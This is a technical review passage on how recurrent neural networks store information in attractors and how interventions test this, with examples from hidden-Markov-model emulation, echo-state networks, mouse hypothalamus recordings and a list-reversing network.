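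The metric compares only states that the chosen inputs produce, so it cannot show whether the torus in the memory task attracts nearby states. If the torus did not attract them, noise would soon ruin the memory. Testing this requires pushing the state off the manifold, or computing the Jacobian in directions in which the inputs do not move the state. An attractor analysis does this routinely, so the two methods complement each other.

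### Random switching around a single fixed point

The context network settled because the average strengths of its inputs were constant. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose task depends on random input that never stops. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Their simplest case had two hidden states, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state nearly always emitted the first symbol, and the other the third.

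One study trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into symbol sequences with the same statistics as those produced by a process with hidden states. Without input, every trained network had only one fixed point, although an obvious solution would have been to use one attractor for each hidden state and let the noise push the network between them.

With the noise on, the state of a network trained on the two-state model travelled around a closed orbit. It slowed down in two regions, each associated with a different symbol, and moved quickly between them. Torre and colleagues divided the orbit by how many steps passed before the most likely symbol changed. In the slow regions, the change took more than eight steps, and the state was locally stable. Next came a "kick zone", where the change took two to eight steps and a few directions were unstable. After that, the symbol changed within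 two steps, almost regardless of the noise.

Holding the input at its average, the usual remedy, does not help here because the noise averages to zero, which is the same as no input. The noise still has a net effect because the network's ReLU units set negative values to zero. For example, inputs of 1 and −1 average to 0, but a ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, which average to 0.5.

Torre and colleagues traced the switching to individual units. In the network for two hidden states, two groups of three "kick neurons" stayed off in the slow regions and came close to their threshold in the kick zones, where a small fluctuation could turn them on. Two larger populations, about 70 units in total, accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached the matching population, kept the state trapped in its slow region. Doubling the activity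 of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the opposite region. Similar changes to other units left the switching intact.

This meets the third standard from the first section, and the explanation makes little use of attractors. The number of slow regions does not always match the number of hidden states. For chains of up to five hidden states, the networks produced the intermediate probabilities by changing the angle between the output weights and the orbit, without adding slow regions to the orbit.

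It is less clear how closely the networks reproduce the random timing of a hidden Markov model. With a 5% chance of switching at each step, a hidden state lasts 20 steps on average, but its chance of ending doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests more regular intervals. Most of the statistics they compared concern single symbols or pairs of successive symbols, so they are a weak test of this difference.

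### Noise and direction on a learned manifold

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, approached random dynamics from the other side, by choosing the dynamics first and fitting a network to them. They gave the network low-rank weights, W = ΓV, so that a state of n units always has the form Γy + b, where y contains only a few numbers. Apart from noise, y then follows

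dy/dt = −y + V tanh(Γy + b) + c.

The right-hand side, apart from −y, is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the recurrent network can follow almost any smooth flow on its flat manifold. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used 64 units for a noisy oscillator and 1,024 for a chaotic system. They restricted the noise to directions within the manifold.

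In one example, y moved in a plane with four energy wells, each storing a memory. A constant input tilted the energy landscape to make the chosen well the deepest. In other examples, an added current carried the state from well to well in a fixed order, as in recalling a sequence. This current was designed to leave the long-run distribution of states unchanged.

To interpret a network, an analyst has to look at how its activity moves as well as where it collects. For example, a state that wanders at random around a ring with no preferred direction spends equal time at every angle, and it still does if it also moves clockwise at a constant speed. A plot of where the activity collects would look the same in both cases, even though only the network with the clockwise motion goes through its memories in order. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained their networks to follow prescribed equations,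 so their results show what recurrent networks can do, but not what they learn from a task.

### Attractors for driven networks

Some researchers still describe a network by its attractors but include the effect of input. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) represents a network as a directed graph. The nodes are the network's stable fixed points without input, and an edge from one node to another means that a large enough push moves the state from the first fixed point into the second's basin of attraction. The size of the smallest such push is the edge's excitability threshold.

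They illustrate this with a hand-built network that stores two bits. In its simplest form, each bit has its own unit, which follows

x(t+1) = tanh(3x(t) + 6u(t)).

Without input, the stable points are about 0.995 and −0.995, and the boundary between their basins is 0, so the excitability threshold is 0.995. If the state starts at the positive point, an input of 1 barely changes it because tanh is already saturated, while an input of −1 moves it to −0.995 in one step. An input of −0.4 moves it only to 0.53, and it returns to 0.995 if the input then stops.

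The inputs may be unable to push the state toward the nearest point of another basin. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, input-driven threshold that counts only states the inputs can produce, so it is never smaller than the first. The ordinary threshold is a better guide to how well a memory resists noise, while the input-driven threshold is better for judging how easily the task's inputs can change that memory.

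For larger networks, they extract the graph from a recorded trajectory. They tested this on an echo state network, which has random recurrent weights and feeds its trained output back into itself. The graph explained how the network switched between memories and why it sometimes made mistakes. The activity was mostly low-dimensional, but the network occasionally used additional dimensions to switch. An analyst who kept only the directions with the most variance could miss these switches, much as the brief effect of "not" hardly showed up in the main dimensions of the sentiment networks.

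*Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that N units are enough to build almost any graph of this kind with N states, with each connection weight taking one of only four values. But describing the network as a graph requires the input to be absent most of the time, so that the state can return to a node between pulses.

*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) introduced the echo index, the number of stable responses that a network can have to the same changing input sequence. If the index is 1, all typical starting states eventually lead to the same trajectory. With an index of 2, the starting state can determine which of two stable responses the network settles into.

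*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) shows that under weak input, a network's echo index equals its number of attractors without input. Under strong input, the index falls to 1. At intermediate input strengths, it also depends on how many times in a row each input can occur.

In the one-bit unit, the echo index can change with the timing of the input pulses, even when their strength and the attractors without input stay the same. If pulses of −0.4 always have at least two blank steps between them, a state that starts near 0.995 recovers after every pulse and one that starts near −0.995 stays there, so the echo index is 2. If two pulses arrive in a row, they move the upper state from 0.995 to 0.53 and then to −0.68, from which it continues to the lower point. Both starting states then lead to the same trajectory, so the echo index is 1.

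Those attractors can still matter when the echo index is 1. With full pulses of 1 and −1, the first pulse erases any trace of the starting state, so the echo index is again 1. But the two stable points still store the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrives, which is the unit's task.

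## Testing whether a network uses the attractors found in it

A trained network can have a line attractor without relying on it to produce its answers, and other networks or brains that do the same task may not have one. An analyst has to change the network to test whether it uses the attractor, and compare many networks to test whether they share it.

### Same task, same attractors?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks on the three-bit memory task, on generating a sine wave whose frequency the input sets, and on keeping a running total of one of two noisy inputs. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, 96 in all. They trained each combination from 30 random starts, which gave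 2,880 networks per task.

One study compared the geometry of pairs of networks by measuring how well a linear transformation could line up their activity on the same inputs. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. An untrained network sometimes resembled a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

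The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues represented each network as a graph with a node for every fixed point. They started the state close to one fixed point 100 times and counted how often it ended at each of the others. The graphs were very similar across all architectures, with eight stable points and saddles through which the state moves between them.

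Two details weaken the case for universality. First, the comparison requires equal numbers of fixed points, so it excluded networks with an unusual number (fewer than 10%), which are the most likely to have a different structure. Second, every architecture had an approximate line attractor in the running-total task, but the plain networks stored the total in a single mode, while the gated ones spread it over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. Deleting one mode could therefore ruin a plain network's memory but have little effect on a gated network's.

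Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest case is a network of two units,

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), with x(0) = (1, 0),

which has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Training can change only the four entries of W. Among 10,000 trained networks, they found qualitatively different solutions. In one, the state settles at a stable fixed point near (0, 1). In another, it follows a limit cycle that passes near this target. In a third, it passes through the target and then decays to zero. All three give the right answer at time 10, but only in the first does the attractor give the answer.

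They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks: comparing two pulses separated by a delay, comparing two time intervals, and reproducing an interval. In the pulse task, some networks stored the size of the first pulse at slow points and others on limit cycles. Both kinds performed well within the range used in training, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a network that used limit cycles began to oscillate. When Turner and colleagues reduced each network's long-run behaviour to a graph, they found only a handful of graphs for each task.

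They attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to the choice of tasks and to their use of unusual inputs. An interval can be timed in several ways. A three-bit memory must hold any of eight outputs for an unpredictable time, which seems to leave little room for anything but eight stable states, though other solutions do exist.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found such solutions by training a new network with an extra penalty. The penalty is large when a linear function of the new network's activity can predict the activity of an ordinary trained network. It ignores the part of the activity that drives the output, which has to be similar in both networks. If they had instead penalised how well the ordinary network's activity predicts the new network's, the new network could have kept a copy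 of the ordinary solution and added irrelevant activity to it.

On a running-total task with two contexts, all 40 ordinary networks learned the usual pair of line attractors. On the same task, the penalised networks had only unstable fixed points and stored the total in oscillating activity. In the three-bit memory task, they had no stable points for the eight outputs. In a task that required remembering an angle, the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay instead of staying on a ring.

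The ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions. With strong noise, some penalised networks did better, including one that remembered angles more accurately when the delay was also long. The usual attractors therefore reflect what standard training favours more than what these tasks require. The penalised networks may still have attractors of another kind, such as limit cycles, which a search for fixed points does not find. Qian and Pehlevan compare them to Park and colleagues' proposal for storing memories in the relative timing of two oscillators.

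### Measuring how similar two networks' dynamics are

Comparing thousands of networks by inspecting their fixed points is impractical, so researchers need a single number for the difference between two networks. Dynamical similarity analysis provides one:

1. Record the activity of both networks over time.
2. Expand the activity at each moment into a longer list of numbers.
3. For each network, fit the matrix A that best predicts the next list from the current one.
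4. Rotate or reflect one matrix until it matches the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

In symbols, the distance is

d(A₁, A₂) = min |A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹|,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The longer lists help because a nonlinear system can look nearly linear in a space with more dimensions. The freedom to rotate means that two networks can count as identical even if different units do the same job.

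Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this measure to 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They also compared the networks' weights, after reordering the units to match as well as possible, and their errors on trials or delays twice as long as in training. "Degeneracy" here means that networks solve the same task in different ways. Four factors changed how much the networks differed:

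| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More varied | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | More varied | More varied |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high-rank or non-sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is strong when training reshapes a network's internal representations, and weak when the network mostly reuses the random ones it started with. In the feature learning row, networks with more similar dynamics on the training task behaved less similarly on longer trials. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause.

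In one of their experiments, networks that normally reported only which of two pulses was larger also had to report the size of the difference. The networks developed additional line attractors and became more alike. The attractors in a trained network therefore depend on details of the required output that an experimenter may regard as minor. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports several internal solutions to one task and recommends repeating training to separate robust features of a mechanism from accidents of a single run.

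The distance between two matrices does not always reflect differences that matter to a task. Suppose two networks each store a number, and at each step one multiplies it by 0.999 and the other by 1.001. The distance between these factors is only 0.002. After 30 steps the stored values are 97% and 103% of the original, but after 2,000 steps they are 14% and 738%. Factors of 0.5 and 0.6 are 50 times as far apart, yet both networks would lose practically all of the number after 20 steps.

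Ságodi and Park (2025), in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis*, propose comparing systems over the time a task lasts. Their method compares a network with a small library of ideal systems, or archetypes: a single stable point, two stable points, a line attractor with ends, a ring attractor and a limit cycle. If a(t) is a path of the network and b(t) is the matching path of an archetype, the mismatch is the average over starting states of

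∫₀ᵀ |a(t) − Φ(b(t))| dt.

T is the length of the task. Φ is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that can bend the archetype to fit the network. A sufficiently complicated Φ could make a poor match look good, so the comparison also includes a measure of how much Φ changes the archetype. The starting states come from the region that the network uses.

A small disturbance breaks a ring attractor into isolated fixed points, so a classification based on final states would change immediately. But when Ságodi and Park increased the disturbance, the mismatch with the ideal ring grew only slowly, consistent with the error bound for slow manifolds. Their method also matched three standard oscillators to the limit cycle. Dynamical similarity analysis did not clearly identify the imperfect rings or the oscillators, and it did not rate systems as similar to noisy versions of themselves.

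The match depends on T and on the library. The two-unit network with a 1% change in one parameter would match a line attractor for a task that lasts ten units of time, but a single stable point for one that lasts 1,000. A system with two separate line attractors matched the archetype with two stable points because the library had nothing closer. The method takes more computation than dynamical similarity analysis, and Ságodi and Park have applied it only to systems without changing input. Because it compares paths, it can show that a network behaves like a ring for the length of a task, but not that the network's answers depend on the ring.

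### Attractors that exist only in the fitted model

An analyst of an artificial network at least knows that the attractor exists, but in a brain even this is uncertain, because researchers usually find the attractor in a model fitted to a small sample of neurons.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two networks that add up an input. One has a line attractor, and the other is a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes activity only to the next. The chain has no slow mode, so it remembers an input only for as long as the signal takes to travel along it.

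They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five state variables. Both models reproduced the recordings very well. To test for a line attractor, they used a score from earlier work,

log₂(τ₁/τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's two longest time constants. The earlier work treated a score above 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. For the chain, this slow mode was an artefact. A model with five variables can't contain a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory through strong feedback.

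More data would not necessarily help. Take the two equations from the section on transients, dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −y, and add independent noise of equal strength to both. Suppose an analyst records only x, for an unlimited time, and fits the model dx/dt = −x + ax + noise. The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for such cases gives

a = 10² / (10² + 2) ≈ 0.98.

The fitted model has a time constant of 1/(1 − a) = 51, although both time constants in the real system are 1. The error arises because y is usually high when x is high, so the effect of y appears in the fitted model as feedback from x onto itself.

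An experimenter could expose the mistake by pushing x up by 1 and waiting three units of time. About 5% of the push would remain in the real system, while the model predicts 94%. Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing neural activity to check a proposed attractor. Partial recordings did not produce false attractors when the connections between neurons were symmetric, but with other kinds of connections, fitted nonlinear models could acquire extra stable points or limit cycles.

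*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) ran this kind of test on models of a simulated zebrafish, whose true wiring is known. A model given no information about the wiring largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and replaced it with false feedback within the second group. When the researchers pushed the models into a saturated state and let them relax, this model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates. A model given the connections between the two groups, but not their strengths, followed the true path closely.

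*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated nerve cell and concluded that a model can recover the cell's hidden states without recovering its mechanism.

### What an intervention has to show

The claim that a network stores a quantity on an attractor manifold makes three predictions about what happens when an experimenter disturbs the network:

| Intervention | Prediction | Explanation it rules out |
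|---|---|---|
| Push the state along the manifold | The displacement lasts, and the output changes to match | Position on the manifold only reflects the current input, or has no effect on the output |
| Push the state off the manifold | The displacement soon fades | Activity is slow in every direction, for example because each unit is slow |
| Remove the manifold | The network loses the ability, but keeps others | The network has the manifold but does not depend on it |

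The two-unit line attractor shows what the results should look like. A push of (0.1, −0.1) along the line moves the state from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3), where it stays. A push of (0.1, 0.1) from the same starting point moves it off the line to (0.7, 0.5), and it returns to (0.6, 0.4). Halving the inhibition between the units removes the line, so any difference between them fades with a time constant of 2 and the network no longer stores it.

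Testing a line attractor by removing it requires a control, because almost any large change can damage a network. For instance, raising the constant drive to both units from 1 to 1.1 moves the line without destroying it, so the memory should survive. If this reduced performance as much as removing the line did, the drop after removal would be weak evidence that the network uses the line.

The waiting time after a push also matters. A feedforward chain retains the push's effect for a time roughly proportional to its number of stages, so it could look like a line attractor in a short experiment. The difference is that activity in a chain moves on to other units instead of keeping the same pattern, as it would on a line attractor. For a slow manifold, the effect has to last only as long as the task, and some drift is expected.

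The text classifiers would be easy to test this way. If the state is pushed along the line after word 25 of a 175-word review, about 86% of the push should remain at the end, assuming an eigenvalue of 0.999. Almost nothing should remain of an equal push in a direction with a time constant of ten words. The published test removed the directions that carry the effect of words such as "not", so it provides good evidence about those transients but not about the line.

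### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

The hypothalamus is a brain region best known for its role in innate behaviours. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reported a line attractor there in male mice. Position along the line seemed to represent how aggressive a mouse was, and remained informative during pauses between attacks. This interpretation relied on a model fitted to recordings, and the same approach also produced a line for the simulated feedforward chain.

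Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) therefore disturbed the activity directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They held mice's heads still while the mice watched other mice fight, and found that watching also produced activity along the line. Keeping the head still let them use a microscope to identify the neurons that contributed to the line and then activate chosen neurons with light.

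Repeated pulses to these neurons added up and moved the state along the line, and the activity persisted after the pulses ended. When the pulses instead pushed the state off the line, it quickly returned, so the recorded activity cannot all be slow to change. Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single neurons and found that those contributing to the line preferentially influenced one another, as expected if feedback between them maintains the activity.

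The experiment provides less evidence about behaviour, because a mouse with its head fixed can't attack. We still don't know whether pushing neural activity along the line would make a free mouse more aggressive. The first section's experiment on movement choices in mice did link disturbed activity to behaviour, but it involved two discrete states rather than a line.

The oestrus cycle may provide a natural version of the removal test. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a line attractor in female mice that appears and disappears with the cycle, and activity along it is stronger in more receptive females. The neurons involved causally control receptivity, but switching them off removes everything they do, so it doesn't isolate the attractor's effect. Hormones also change much else in the brain, so the attractor's disappearance is only suggestive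 evidence that it affects receptivity.

### Changing the connections of trained networks

Experimenters can change any weight in an artificial network, but they need to know which of thousands to change. To address this, Langdon and Engel fitted a small circuit to a large network in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025). They studied the same kind of task as Mante and colleagues, in which the context determines which of two kinds of evidence is relevant.

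*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* gives the equations. The small circuit has a few nodes, with activity x, and follows

τ dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_inp u),

where u is the input and f is the large network's own activation function. A matrix Q turns the state of the circuit into a predicted state Qx of the large network. The fit minimises three things together: the error in the output, the difference between Qx and the large network's activity, and the size of the circuit's weights. Before fitting, the researchers reduced the large network's activity to 30 dimensions, which kept more than 99% of its variance.

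The matrix Q also translates a change in the circuit into a change in the large network. Each node corresponds to one column of Q, which is a pattern across the large network's units. Strengthening the connection from node j to node i by δ therefore amounts to adding

δ q_i q_jᵀ

to the large network's recurrent weights, where q_i and q_j are the two columns. This spreads a small change over many weights at once. Deleting single units would be a much blunter test, because each unit takes part in several patterns.

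In the fitted circuit, nodes that represent the context inhibit responses to irrelevant evidence. Langdon and Engel made corresponding changes to the weights of the large network, and its choices changed as predicted from the circuit. Methods that look for correlations between activity and task variables can find a clear pattern that has no effect on behaviour, and this test rules out that possibility. The test meets the third standard from the first section for a suppression mechanism, but not for a line attractor that stores the decision.

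It also differs from the explanation by Mante and colleagues. In their network, irrelevant evidence still moved the state sideways, but the selection vector kept that evidence out of the running total. In the fitted circuit, the context weakens the response to irrelevant evidence. Each explanation may be correct for its own network, since *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that the choice of activation function influences which circuit a network learns. An intervention on one network therefore does not establish how another network does the same task.

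In diffusion models, a push off the data manifold should fade whether or not an attractor explains anything else about the model, because training teaches the denoiser to remove noise. A more informative test would shift a partly generated image along the manifold and check whether the finished image keeps the change. Memon and colleagues prevented copying by changing when guidance began, but this altered the forces on the partly generated image without shifting the image directly.

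Tests on language models also cover only part of the list. Wang and colleagues edited words, which disturbed a cycle in the text rather than in a model's internal states. Ren and Liu started their puzzle-solving network from many states, but did not remove the wrong fixed point to see whether accuracy improved. None of these studies combined all three interventions. It is hard to judge how rare this combination is across the field, because researchers may describe the same experiment without mentioning attractors.

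### A symbolic account of a list-reversing network

Some interventions support descriptions that do not involve attractors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Each network has an encoder, which compresses the list into a single vector, and a decoder, which writes the reversed list from that vector. All ten were 100% correct on new lists.

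They proposed that the vector has the form

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

f_i is a vector for a letter, and r_i is a vector for its position. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b rearrange the result. In the simplest case, each position has its own slot, so if A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the list C A becomes (3, 1).

To test the formula, McCoy and colleagues fitted its vectors to the encoder's output, then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the formula's output instead. When the formula identified each letter's position by counting from both ends of the list, the decoder in every network still wrote the correct answer for at least 99.98% of test lists. Counting only from the end worked nearly as well. Counting only from the beginning worked poorly, as did recording which letters were present but not their order. A version with 729 possible roles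 for the letters did worse than the version that counted from both ends, which had 21, so the latter did not succeed just because it had more adjustable numbers.

The symbolic formula passed the kind of replacement test that the linearised text classifier failed, and it is far more compact than a list of attractors. If each of the more than 321 million lists of one to six letters had its own stable point, there would be too many to catalogue, but the formula needs only 26 letter vectors and 21 position vectors.

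The formula also predicts the effect of editing a vector. If positions are counted from the beginning, subtracting the vector for Q S from the vector for V S and adding the result to the vector for Q M Z should give the vector for V M Z. McCoy and colleagues report successful edits of a similar kind in a large language model. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. Such an edit resembles a push along a manifold that changes the output as predicted.

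The other two interventions concern stability, which the formula does not describe. The decoder still works with the formula's vectors, which differ slightly from the encoder's, so it tolerates small displacements. But these displacements might fade, stay the same or grow without yet affecting the answer. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the replacement test shows that the formula contains all the information the decoder needs, but a formula that counts from both ends would also fit a network that counts from only one. They do not claim that the encoder computes its vectors by multiplying letters and positions.

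The symbolic account therefore competes with attractors only as a description of what a state contains, since it does not explain how the state lasts. Both accounts can be true of the three-bit memory. Its eight stable points lie roughly at the corners of a cube, so three vectors, one for each bit, are enough to locate them all. The formula for these locations is of the same kind as the symbolic one, with +1 and −1 in place of letters and the three channels in place of positions. It gives the location of each memory, and the stability of the points explains why the memory survives until the next pulse. The list-reversing decoder may not need stable points, because it has to keep its remaining letters for at most six steps.
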